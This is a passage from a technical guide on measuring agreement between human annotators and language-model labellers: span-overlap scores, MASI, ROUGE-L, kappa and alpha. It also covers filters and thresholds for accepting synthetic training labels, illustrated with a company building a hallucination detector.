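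Bar-Shalom and colleagues use a monitor to look for hallucinations, which here means statements that the source doesn't support. The monitor needs a label for every token, but the annotations mark spans of characters, which may begin or end in the middle of a token. The researchers label a token as hallucinated if any of its characters falls within a marked span. Requiring the whole token to lie inside the span would have dropped tokens at the edges, and they preferred to mark slightly too much.

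The choice of rule matters most for short spans. Many models attach the space before a word to the word's first token. If an annotator marks "three days" starting from the letter "t", a rule that keeps only tokens fully inside the span can drop "three" and keep only "days". If another program's rule keeps both words, the two versions of the same annotation have a J of only 0.5. Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoided this by using the same rule for all six of their main models and for both the published annotations and their own.

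They also group the tokens of a reply into blocks of eight and label a block as hallucinated if any token in it is. One marked character can therefore make eight tokens positive. This is reasonable for an alarm, but using it to compare two annotators would hide most of their disagreements about boundaries.

Overlap also depends on whether the program compares words or their positions. Suppose "three days" appears twice in a reply, and the teacher marks the first occurrence while the annotator marks the second. The overlap is 1 if the program compares words and 0 if it compares positions. Comparing positions is better for spans in the same text, but a teacher that returns copied text doesn't give their positions. The sentence numbers in the company's prompt mostly solve this problem.

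### When two spans match

Counting hits and misses requires a rule for when a partial overlap counts as a match. Papers often report a "strict" score and a "relaxed" one, but they define "relaxed" differently. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), which measures how the choice of reference labels changes a benchmark score, uses a relaxed rule that ignores the label but requires identical boundaries. The relaxed rule in *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), a benchmark for removing personal details from text, requires the same label but accepts any overlap.

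*CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark on relations that hold only under certain conditions, has a relaxed rule that requires a J of at least 0.3. *TAB-PO* (2026), which trains models to produce structured output, requires either a J of at least 0.6 or one span that fully contains the other. If the annotators gave the two vaccine spans the same label, the spans would match under the rules in *MultiGraSCCo* and *CondRelBench* but not under the other two.

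Under the rule in *TAB-PO*, which accepts containment, a teacher could get an F1 of 1 by marking an entire reply as unsupported. Its one span would contain every span the annotator had marked, so it would be a true positive and the annotator's spans would all count as found. A threshold on J prevents this, because the union in its denominator would include every word in the reply.

Another scoring rule gives partial matches half credit. When Ventirozos and colleagues rescored one of their models this way, its F1 rose from 59.0% to 63.3%. The model's output was the same, so a reader comparing F1 scores from different papers would need to know which rule each paper used.

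### Several spans, or none

A reply can contain several unsupported claims, and the teacher may return them in a different order or split one into two. *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts with marked causes and effects, pairs each annotation from one person with at most one from the other, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the best total score. The average token F1 over the pairs is 0.92 for causes and 0.85 for effects.

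Taking the best remaining match for each item in turn is simpler than finding the optimal pairing but can give a lower total. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which taking the best single match first yields an average of 0.80 and the optimal pairing yields 0.84, though it reports no noticeable difference between the two methods on its own data. Unmatched items matter more, because an average over matched pairs leaves them out, so a teacher that found one claim of three and marked it perfectly would score 1. Wullschleger and colleagues instead double the sum of the pair scores and divide by the total number of items on both sides, which gives that teacher 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.

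If neither the teacher nor the annotator marks anything, J and Dice are both 0 / 0, so a value has to be set by convention. Ventirozos and colleagues count two empty answers as full agreement. In one of their tasks, people linked phrases in adverts to entries in a manufacturer's catalogue. Of 118 pairs of answers, 38 had identical links and 24 had no links in either answer. Exact match was 52.5% and average Dice was 0.686. Excluding the empty pairs would lower these to about 40% and 0.61.

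When two labels both mark nothing in a sentence, their agreement is informative, because a detector should not mark supported sentences. But if each such pair scores 1, the average has the same weakness as accuracy, and a teacher that never marks anything will score well on the company's replies. The company should report a separate score for sentences with at least one marked claim.

### Averaging

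Suppose the teacher marks a 30-word claim in one reply perfectly and misses a two-word claim in another. Averaging the F1 of the two replies gives 0.50. Pooling all the words first gives a precision of 30 / 30 and a recall of 30 / 32, for an F1 of 0.97. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), which covers posts about substance use, pools by summing the overlapping tokens of all spans of a type before dividing. Pooling gives long spans more weight, so one long claim can outweigh several short ones. That makes it a poor choice for a company that cares about how many false claims its detector finds.

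An overall F1 also depends on how the categories are weighted. The annotators of *MultiGraSCCo* reached an F1 of 0.83 when every annotation counted equally (the micro average) and 0.72 when every category did (the macro average). Times and references to medical staff made up 82% of the annotations and had F1 scores of about 0.85. The category for socioeconomic and criminal history had an F1 of 0.33, but with only 14 annotations it hardly affected the micro average.

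Because each score depends on so many choices, an F1 of 0.8 between annotators can't be called good in general. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, recommends comparing scores obtained under the same set-up instead of judging each one in isolation.

### Sets of labels

J and Dice also work when each item has a set of labels. Chacón Menke and colleagues, for example, gave each sentence in a set of reasoning traces up to three labels. Suppose one annotator chooses only "legal concern" and another chooses "legal concern", "user's motive" and "planning". They share one of the three labels chosen, so J is 0.33. J would also be 0.33 if the first had chosen "legal concern" and "refusal" and the second "legal concern" and "planning". J does not distinguish these cases, although in the first case one annotator may have stopped early, and in the second each chose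 a label the other did not.

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced a score that separates these cases. MASI multiplies J by a weight:

- 1 if the two sets are identical
- 2/3 if one set contains the other
- 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks
- 0 if they share nothing

The first pair above scores 0.33 × 2/3 = 0.22, and the second scores 0.33 × 1/3 = 0.11. This weighting suits tasks in which people mostly disagree by leaving labels out, as they did in the car adverts. But a teacher that adds a wrong label to a correct set also gets the milder 2/3 weight, because MASI gives the same score whichever set contains the other. Some papers report the MASI distance, which is 1 minus the score, so a low distance means good agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that MASI, unlike kappa,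 does not correct for agreement by chance.

### Word order and ROUGE-L

For whole sentences, a set of words loses too much, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. ROUGE-L takes order into account. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed it to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

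recall R = LCS / m, precision P = LCS / n, and F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P).

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2 × LCS / (m + n). "The drug is safe" has four words and "The drug is not safe" has five. All four words of the first appear in order in the second, so the score is 8 / 9, or 0.89.

The first two rows below use Lin's examples, one of them ungrammatical.

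| First text | Second text | Dice on words | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police killed the gunman | Police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Police killed the gunman | The gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| If the lamp is broken, call us | Call us if the lamp is broken | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The drug is safe | The drug is not safe | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The drug is safe | The lamp is new | 0.50 | 0.50 |
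| Summarise this article | Write a short overview of the text below | 0 | 0 |

Unlike Dice, ROUGE-L gives a lower score when the gunman does the killing. It also gives a lower score to the harmless rearrangement of the lamp sentence, because it counts only one of the two blocks that changed places. Neither score reflects meaning in the last three rows. The two contradictory statements get the highest score of the three, two sentences about different things get 0.50 because they share "the" and "is", and two versions of the same instruction get 0.

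Common adjustments make the scores more accurate for some pairs and less accurate for others. Stemming reduces words to a common form, so that "killed" and "kill" match. This raises both scores in the first row to 1.00, but it also raises Dice in the second row to 1.00, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings. Removing very common words eliminates the false match between the drug and the lamp. However, many standard lists of such words include "not", and without it the two statements about the drug become identical.

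The setting of β can matter as much. Lin notes that the Document Understanding Conference, which ran large comparisons of summarisation systems, set β so high that only recall counted. "The drug is not safe" would then score a perfect 1 against the reference "The drug is safe".

*Self-Instruct* added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there was below 0.7. That rule would let in both versions of the summarising instruction. It would reject "Explain why the drug is not safe" if the pool already contained "Explain why the drug is safe" (ROUGE-L 0.92), although the two tasks need different answers.

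### Comparing meaning instead of words

Word overlap works reasonably well when a teacher and an annotator mark parts of the same text, because any words they share are the same words in that text. It is much less reliable when two people or models write their answers separately. Three kinds of model can compare such answers by meaning.

The method that takes the least compute uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, like those Mishra and colleagues used to find similar examples. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings. It can be high for texts that share no words, such as "summarise" and "write a short overview". But developers usually train these models to recognise similar texts, and similar texts can have different meanings. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" describe the same property of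 the same drug, so their embeddings may well be close too.

A second kind of model estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Wullschleger and colleagues treat two texts as equivalent if each entails the other, and combine the two probabilities as √(P(a ⇒ b) × P(b ⇒ a)). The score is low if either probability is low. For example, "Customers may return any item within 30 days" entails "You can return the lamp within 30 days", but the reverse is not true. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the score would be 0.22. A low score is correct when the company wants to know whether the two sentences mean the same thing, but to check whether a document supports a reply, it needs only the probability that the document entails the reply.

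The third option is to ask a general language model to judge the pair. Wullschleger and colleagues compared all three options with word-based scores, using medical texts for which they already knew how much the annotators agreed. They used each measure to calculate agreement from the free text, then recorded how far the result was from the known value, with both values on the scale of Cohen's kappa. The table shows these errors for captions of skin images and for radiologists' descriptions of chest X-rays.

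| Measure | Skin images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.174 | 0.375 |
| Jaccard on words | 0.065 | 0.344 |
| Embeddings (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| Entailment (PubMedBERT) | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Judge that writes out a probability (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Judge scored by its probability of "yes" (MedGemma-4B) | 0.005 | 0.258 |

On the X-rays, the measures of meaning were clearly better than counting words, but on the skin images, Jaccard did about as well as most of them. The most accurate measure on the skin images was among the less accurate ones on the X-rays, so a project can't safely choose a measure from someone else's results. These numbers describe average agreement over a whole dataset, where scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low. The errors don't cancel out when a rule accepts or rejects single items by their scores.

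In another experiment, Wullschleger and colleagues took terms from medical vocabularies, replaced them with synonyms, and swapped some for a different concept. When the different concept was a near miss (closely related, more general or similar in spelling), the embeddings' errors grew considerably on short disease names. The errors of the Qwen judge that wrote out a probability barely changed. But the language models, including that judge, took roughly a thousand times as long as the embeddings and 50 to 100 times as long as the entailment models. The medical entailment model had trouble with near misses in longer definitions. All the judges were small and answered without reasoning first, so a current frontier model would probably do better at a higher price.

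A judge can also make mistakes that word matching would not. Bar-Shalom and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B mark unsupported statements in replies and checked 220 of its spans by hand. Most of its errors were false alarms. For example, it marked "located in Santa Barbara, CA" as unsupported because the address field in the restaurant's record was empty, even though the record gave Santa Barbara as the city. A search of the record for "Santa Barbara" would have found the match.

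The verdicts of stronger judges still depend on how strictly they read the question. Ventirozos and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to check 1,445 links between phrases in adverts and catalogue entries. The two models gave the same verdict on 98.6% of the links, mostly because they accepted nearly all of them. At least one model rejected 37 links, but both rejected only 17 of these. About half of the 20 disagreements depended on how strictly the judge read the advert.

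## Rules for accepting or rejecting a single generated item

An acceptance rule decides whether a generated item goes into the training set. Some rules only check for format errors, such as a claim that the teacher copied inaccurately from the reply. Others compare the item with items already collected or with a reference, such as a human label or a second attempt by the teacher, often using an overlap score. A novelty ceiling rejects an item that overlaps too much with those already collected, while an agreement floor rejects one that overlaps too little with the reference. A rule's yield is the share of generated items it keeps.

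### Novelty ceilings

The ceiling of 0.7 on ROUGE-L in *Self-Instruct* removes near-copies, which take as much compute to train on as other examples but add little. It doesn't check whether an answer is right, because it compares only the instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 random instructions from the finished dataset, each with one instance. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, the output was correct in 58%, and all three conditions were met in 54%.

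Another rule in the same pipeline dropped instances that had the same input but different outputs, since at least one of the outputs was probably wrong. But this catches an error only if the model writes the same input twice.

A ceiling on similarity becomes stricter as the pool grows, because each new item has to differ from more existing ones. The order in which items arrive also matters, because if two instructions are too similar, the first one stays even if the second is better.

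For the company with 400 replies, a ceiling on ROUGE-L could remove some of the most useful examples. If the teacher adds an unsupported claim of eight words to a supported reply of 60 words, the ROUGE-L score between the two versions is 2 × 60 / (60 + 68) = 0.94. A ceiling of 0.7 would reject the new version, although the two differ only in the claim the detector has to find. The company could instead apply the ceiling to the added claims alone, which would reject repeats of the same invented delivery date.

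### Agreement with a human label

An agreement floor based on gold labels is useful when people have labelled one property of the items and the project needs another. If every item already had a gold label for the property it needs, the project would not need a teacher. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wanted rationales, the words in a sentence that justify its label. They had two collections with human labels for whole sentences but no rationales. One contained film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the other, sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or not.

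They began with a third collection, in which people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They used token F1 to compare four models' rationales with the marked words, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then marked rationales by hand in 30 sentences from each of the two target collections and used them to refine the prompt. The prompt asked for the sentence's label, the words that justify it and a short explanation. The best of seven prompts reached a token F1 of 0.66 on the reviews and 0.88 on the grammar sentences.

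When Claude labelled the training sentences, the researchers kept a rationale only if Claude's label for the whole sentence matched the gold label. After light spot-checking, 5,971 review sentences and 2,426 grammar sentences remained for training.

This rule checks only the sentence label, but the student learns from the highlighted words. The rule should remove some bad rationales, because a model that misreads a review will probably highlight the wrong words. But Claude can correctly call a review negative and still highlight words that have little to do with that label. In the prompt tests on reviews, token precision was 0.58, so people had not marked 42% of the words Claude highlighted. With only two possible labels, a guess would also pass half the time.

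The rationales were still useful as training data. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network on Claude's rationales from both collections and tested it on the human rationales for hateful posts. The network reached a token F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the best of 13 existing methods. That result reflects the network's design as well as its training data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the filter.

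In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check human labels. The labels came from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments to which people had attached one or more of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). GPT-4 labelled the same comments, and the researchers dropped every comment for which the human and GPT-4 labels had none in common.

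A comment needed only one shared label to pass, so any Jaccard coefficient above 0 was enough. Even this lowest possible floor removed 61% of the comments, leaving 16,592 of 42,287. That doesn't mean 61% of the human labels were wrong, because people also disagree with each other. When Niu and colleagues had people choose from a list of 30 emotions, the average Jaccard coefficient between two annotators was only 0.20. With an average that low, a floor of 0.5 would reject at least 60% of the pairs of human annotators.

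The rule is also easier to pass when the model chooses more labels. If a person chose one of the 28 labels, a model guessing at random would match it 4% of the time by choosing one label and 18% of the time by choosing five.

Niu and colleagues tested whether the filter helped by training BERT, a small language model, separately on the full set, the filtered set and a random sample the same size as the filtered set. The table gives BERT's scores on the human-labelled test comments.

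| Training data | Comments | F1 | Recall averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 42,287 | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| Comments that passed the filter | 16,592 | 0.442 | 0.499 |
| Random sample | 16,592 | 0.442 | 0.421 |

The filtered set gave better recall than either alternative, but its F1 was no higher than the random sample's. On a test set filtered the same way, F1 rose from 0.578 with the full training set to 0.620 with the filtered one. This is weaker evidence because that test set contained only comments where GPT-4 had partly agreed with the human label.

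Some of the comments dropped because of a disagreement could also have stayed in the training set with a corrected label. In a separate study of GoEmotions comments that GPT-4 and human annotators had labelled differently, evaluators who didn't know the source of each label preferred GPT-4's in 66% of their votes.

### Agreement between repeated answers

New items usually have no human label, so many projects have the teacher label each one several times and compare the results. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, did this with 2,530 texts in which people described their problems to a therapist. The task was to detect ten types of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never get a job. GPT-4 labelled each text five times, and the researchers kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs.

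Suppose a label appears in any one run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. Its chance of appearing in at least four of five is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

A label with *p* = 0.9 passes 92% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.5 passes 19% of the time. Under a rule of three in five, the second label would pass half the time, so the stricter rule is good at removing labels that the model gives inconsistently. But the formula doesn't account for whether a label is right. If the model gives a wrong label in nine runs out of ten, that label also passes 92% of the time.

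Lowering the temperature, the setting for randomness, makes a model repeat itself more, which raises agreement between runs even if the labels are no better. With one of the prompts, GPT-4o's Fleiss' kappa across runs was 0.52 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.63 at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the five runs would be almost identical, and nearly every label would pass.

GPT-4 was the more consistent model, with a kappa of 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5. Sharma and colleagues then showed three psychology experts 101 texts for which GPT-4's label differed from the original human one, and asked which label they agreed with, without revealing the source of either. Each expert chose GPT-4's label about half the time. The experts also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.20, so the comparison could not establish which labels were better.

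A vote is more informative when the project compares it with an answer the teacher reached in another way. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B read two difficult mathematics or science questions, reason about them, and write a new question with its answer. The model then attempted the new question several times without seeing that answer. The researchers kept the question only if the most common answer matched the one written with the question.

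They compared this with a filter that ignores the original answer and keeps a question if its most common answer receives at least half the votes. They trained a student model on each set and averaged its scores on four mathematics and science tests. They also repeated the comparison with 893 questions in every set, because the filters had kept different numbers of questions.

| Rule | Questions kept | Average score | Average score with 893 questions |
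|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,000 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Most common answer has at least half the votes | 4,034 | 55.1 | about 53 |
| Most common answer matches the original | 2,926 | 57.2 | 54.2 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the original answer adds information because the model worked it out while constructing the question and could use details of how the problem was built. In later attempts, the model used only the finished question. If the two answers differ, the original may be wrong, or the question may be too hard for the model to solve reliably. The rule drops the question in both cases, so it also loses some difficult questions with correct answers.

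A low yield can indicate a problem with the teacher. When Qwen wrote its questions and answers without reasoning first, only 646 of 5,000 passed the matching rule, and the student trained on them scored 45.1.

### Round-trip checks

A round-trip check tests a generated question by answering it again. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced it for questions about passages of text, using three separately trained models:

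1. The first model picks a possible answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series.
2. The second model sees the passage and the answer and writes a question: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. The third model sees the passage and the question, but not the answer, and finds an answer of its own.
4. The pair goes into the training set if the two answers match.

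The researchers ran this on eight million stretches of Wikipedia text with two sets of models, each trained on a different collection of human questions. One set produced 2.4 million matching pairs (a yield of 30%) and the other 3.2 million (40%). They inspected 46 pairs that passed and found 39% correct, compared with 16% of 44 pairs that failed.

Most of the accepted pairs were wrong, yet models trained on filtered pairs did better than models trained on unfiltered ones. This may be partly because the accepted pairs were more than twice as likely to be correct. The models were also later trained on human-labelled questions, which could have undone some of the harm from the wrong pairs.

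Requiring answers to match exactly can be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a question about Chicago's population in 1857 is "over 90,000". If the third model returned "90,000", an exact comparison would reject the pair, although most readers would accept both answers. The two answers have a token F1 of 0.67, so a minimum of 0.5 would keep the pair and a minimum of 0.7 would reject it.

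Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, measured how many questions the check rejects. They generated 42,472 questions from answers that people had marked in Wikipedia passages, so any faults had to come from the questions. The check kept 24,310, and the researchers concluded that many of the rejected questions were valid. Filtering raised their own student model's exact match on human questions from 83.4% to 84.0%, but lowered the score of a standard BERT model, which they thought needed more training data, from 79.0% to 76.5%.

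To fix this, they wrote two questions for each answer and checked each one separately, so that a good answer could be kept even if one of its questions failed. This left 47,772 questions and raised exact match to 85.6% for their student and 81.7% for the standard model. The check helped much more when a model had also chosen the answers. In that case, it cut 229,297 questions to 93,866, and their student's score rose from 79.1% to 86.3%.

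The same idea works for search. In *Promptagator*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed a language model at most eight examples and had it write search queries for given documents. They kept a query if a search model ranked its source document among the top *K* results. This removes queries so general that many documents would answer them equally well. They had trained the search model on the same unfiltered queries it then checked, and were surprised that the filter still improved the final system considerably.

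A modern teacher can both generate items and check them. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write passages, questions and answers, then check each answer by answering the question again without seeing the first answer. They trained a student on the human data and the generated pairs. On questions about COVID-19, the check raised the student's exact match from 30.8% to 31.9% when GPT-4's prompt contained one example, but lowered it from 31.2% to 30.8% with two. On questions about policy documents, the check lowered exact match from 32.2% to 30.8% with one example and from 31.0% to 30.5% with two.

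Samuel and colleagues suggest that precise examples mattered less for the larger dataset and variety helped more. Another possible factor is that GPT-4 was checking its own work, since a model that misreads a passage once may misread it the same way again. Most of these differences are too small to support one explanation over the other.

The company can use a round-trip check on replies into which its teacher has inserted an unsupported claim. It sends each altered reply to the teacher in a new call, without identifying the inserted claim, and keeps the reply only if the teacher marks that claim and no other. This removes replies whose inserted claim the documents happen to support. It also removes replies whose errors are too subtle for the teacher to detect, which may be the most useful for training the detector.

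### How much a filter improves the labels

Suppose the teacher produces *N* items and a share *a* of them is correct. A rule passes a share *t* of the correct items and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then *a·t·N* correct items and (1 − *a*)·*f·N* wrong items get through. The yield is therefore

yield = *a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*,

and the precision of the accepted items, which is the share of them that is correct, is

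precision = *a·t* / (*a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*).

The rest of the accepted items are wrong, and their share, 1 − precision, is the residual error rate. Dividing the correct accepted items by the wrong ones gives a simpler form:

precision / (1 − precision) = *a* / (1 − *a*) × *t* / *f*.

The left side is the odds that an accepted item is correct, and *a* / (1 − *a*) is the same odds before filtering. So a filter multiplies the odds by *t* / *f*. If correct and wrong items pass equally often, as they might under a novelty ceiling, *t* / *f* is 1 and the precision stays at *a*. A ceiling could lower the precision if wrong items tend to be more unusual than correct ones.

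Alberti and colleagues give the share of correct pairs among those that passed and those that failed, which is enough to work out the other quantities. At a yield of 30%:

- *a* = 0.30 × 0.39 + 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.23
- *t* = 0.30 × 0.39 / 0.23 = 0.51
- *f* = 0.30 × 0.61 / 0.77 = 0.24

The check passed about half of the correct pairs and a quarter of the wrong ones, so it roughly doubled the odds that a pair was correct. This calculation assumes that the 90 inspected pairs were representative of everything that passed or failed. The sample is also small, and with 18 of the 46 accepted pairs correct, the true share among all accepted pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The paper doesn't say which of the two sets the inspected pairs came from. If it was the one with the 40% yield, *t* would be 0.62 and *f* 0.33.

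The next table applies the same pass rates to teachers of different accuracy and compares the results with those of a hypothetical filter that passes 90% of correct items and 20% of wrong ones.

| Share correct before filtering | Precision with *t* = 0.51, *f* = 0.24 | Yield | Precision with *t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.20 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 39% | 30% | 57% | 36% |
| 50% | 68% | 38% | 82% | 55% |
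| 80% | 89% | 46% | 95% | 76% |
| 95% | 98% | 50% | 99% | 87% |

A filter helps less when the teacher is accurate. In the last row, the weaker filter discards half the data to remove about four wrong items in every hundred. Puri and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their check helped a great deal when a model had chosen the answers and much less when people had.

With two filters, the odds that an accepted item is correct are multiplied twice, but only if the filters fail on different items. Two independent checks with the first pair of rates would raise the precision of Alberti's pairs from 39% to 58%, at a yield of about 10%. The gain would be smaller if the second check used the same model and repeated the first one's mistakes.

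### Choosing a threshold on the 160 calibration replies

The company has no gold labels for its new replies, so it has the teacher label each reply twice in separate calls. It calculates the Jaccard coefficient between the words marked in the two runs and keeps the first run's label if the score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, it repeats this comparison on the 160 calibration replies, where it can use the gold labels to measure how often the teacher was right. It counts a reply's label as correct if the teacher marked every claim that people had marked, with a Jaccard coefficient of at least 0.5 for each, and nothing else.

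Suppose neither run marks a claim in 90 of the 160 replies, and 84 of those 90 labels are correct. Two empty answers score 1 by convention, so all 90 replies pass at any threshold.

| Threshold | Kept, of 70 | Correct | Yield | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70 | 42 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 38 | 77% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 34 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 36 | 29 | 51% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 22 | 19 | 31% | 86% |

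The company plots precision against yield and finds that precision rises from 60% at full yield to 86% at a yield of 31%. If it decided beforehand that it needs a precision of at least 80%, it picks the lowest threshold that achieves this, which is 0.8. It can also check how many of the replies added by each lower threshold have correct labels. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce overall precision by just five points, but only five of the nine added replies would have correct labels.

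Pooling all 160 replies would hide much of this. At a threshold of 0.8, 126 replies pass and 113 of them have correct labels, a precision of 90%. In most of the replies that pass, the teacher marked no claims. The filter also changes the mix of labels, because it rejects only replies in which at least one run marked a claim. The share of such replies falls from 44% before filtering to 29% afterwards. The company may have to add rewritten replies so that the detector's training data contains enough unsupported claims.

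The 81% is probably too high. It is based on 36 replies, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The company also chose this threshold because its measured precision was above 80%, and choosing this way tends to favour thresholds whose measured precision is high by chance. If the true figure were 76%, a few lucky replies would be enough to lift the measured one above 80%.

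The same thing happens when a team picks the best of several prompts. Suppose seven prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the company tests each one on a different sample of 160 replies. The best score will be about four points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the company tests all seven prompts on the same replies, because an easy or difficult set affects them all. Mihaila and colleagues selected the best of seven prompts and apparently report its token F1 on the same examples they used to select it, so the 0.66 and 0.88 may be slightly too high.

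The company can get a fairer estimate by dividing the 160 replies into five groups of 32. It chooses a threshold using four groups, measures precision on the fifth, and repeats this until it has measured precision on each group once. Every reply then counts toward the estimate, but none influences the threshold applied to it. The company can still use all 160 replies to choose the final threshold.

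Even a fair estimate applies only to replies like those in the calibration set. At the threshold of 0.8, the rule passes 29 of 42 correct labels (*t* = 0.69) and 7 of 28 wrong ones (*f* = 0.25). Suppose the new replies are about a more complicated product and the teacher's accuracy on replies with marked claims drops from 60% to 40%. If the pass rates stay the same, precision falls from 81% to 65%. The yield falls less, from 51% to 43%, so the company could easily overlook the change.

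### Where 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 come from

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 recur in these papers with little experimental support. *Self-Instruct* sets its ceiling at 0.7 to encourage variety, but doesn't compare it with other values. Yu and colleagues report results for their voting filter only at 0.5. Sharma and colleagues required four runs out of five (0.8) to agree, because they considered a simple majority too weak a sign that the model was certain. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many wrong labels each rule lets through.

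Dai and colleagues chose their cut-off, *K*, by experiment. They tried several values on a separate collection of search queries, found that 1 worked best, and used it for all their other collections. However, *K* is a position in a list of search results, so their finding can't be used to choose a cut-off for an overlap score.

A tested overlap threshold might not transfer to another project either, because how strict it is depends on the overlap score and the length of the spans. The pass rates *t* and *f* also depend on the teacher and the task. To make its own table, the company only had to run the teacher a second time on 160 replies that people had already labelled.

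## Deciding whether a whole batch can be trusted

An acceptance rule sorts items one at a time. After it has run, the company has several thousand silver labels and must decide whether to train on them. People can't check them all, but they can measure how well the teacher agrees with human annotators on items both have labelled, or count the errors in a random sample of the batch.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

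Suppose a person and a model each sort the same 1,000 claims into supported and unsupported.

| | Model: unsupported | Model: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: unsupported | 20 | 35 |
| Person: supported | 35 | 910 |

They agree on 930 claims, or 93%. But both call most claims supported, so they would often agree by accident. Each marks 55 claims, or 5.5%, as unsupported. If they picked those claims at random, they would both mark 0.055 × 0.055 = 0.3% of the claims and both leave 0.945 × 0.945 = 89.3% unmarked, for a chance agreement of 89.6%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two actually cover:

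κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.930 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.33

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it. If each had marked half the claims as unsupported, the same 93% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86. The low kappa in the example reflects a real weakness, because they agreed on only 20 of the 90 claims that at least one of them marked as unsupported.

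Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels drawn from the whole dataset. In the example, *D*ₒ is 0.07 and *D*ₑ is 0.104, so alpha is also 0.33. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. When annotators give each item a set of labels, disagreement is commonly measured with the MASI distance described earlier.

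### The agreement test in Auto-Features

Ventirozos and colleagues used both measures to decide whether a model could label used-car adverts without supervision. The model had to link each phrase that names a feature to the matching entries in the manufacturer's catalogue for that exact car. These catalogues list about 150 features on average. Gemini models first marked the phrases, and more than 40 university students corrected them. For some of these phrases, the students then picked the matching entries from a list of about 16 candidates. They didn't have to be car experts, and they could search the web.

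The students completed about 5,400 of these linking records, but another 9,627 corrected phrases never reached that stage. The researchers wanted Gemini 3.6 Flash to link those phrases, so they first had it redo 1,301 records that people had already linked, using the same candidate lists. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Two people | A person and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
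| Exact match | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Average Dice | 0.686 | 0.774 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.641 (0.549–0.725) | 0.682 (0.653–0.708) |
| Krippendorff's alpha with MASI | 0.556 (0.463–0.642) | 0.679 (0.653–0.706) |

Gemini agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but the two columns describe different records. Only 108 tasks had answers from more than one person, while Gemini redid all 1,301 records in a subset the researchers selected. If the 108 tasks were harder, people would look less consistent than Gemini for that reason alone. Ventirozos and colleagues therefore claim only that Gemini is as reliable as one additional human annotator.

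They also tuned the prompt on the same 1,301 records. Their first version told Gemini to link only clear matches. With it, Gemini found 57% of the links that people had made, and 84% of the links it proposed matched theirs. With the final version, those figures were 63% and 79%. Since about 8% of the candidates were links, the first prompt's kappa works out at roughly 0.66, still slightly above the kappa between two people. The tuning therefore explains only part of Gemini's lead. The 1,301 records also come from just 99 adverts, so they are less varied than the same number of records from separate adverts would be.

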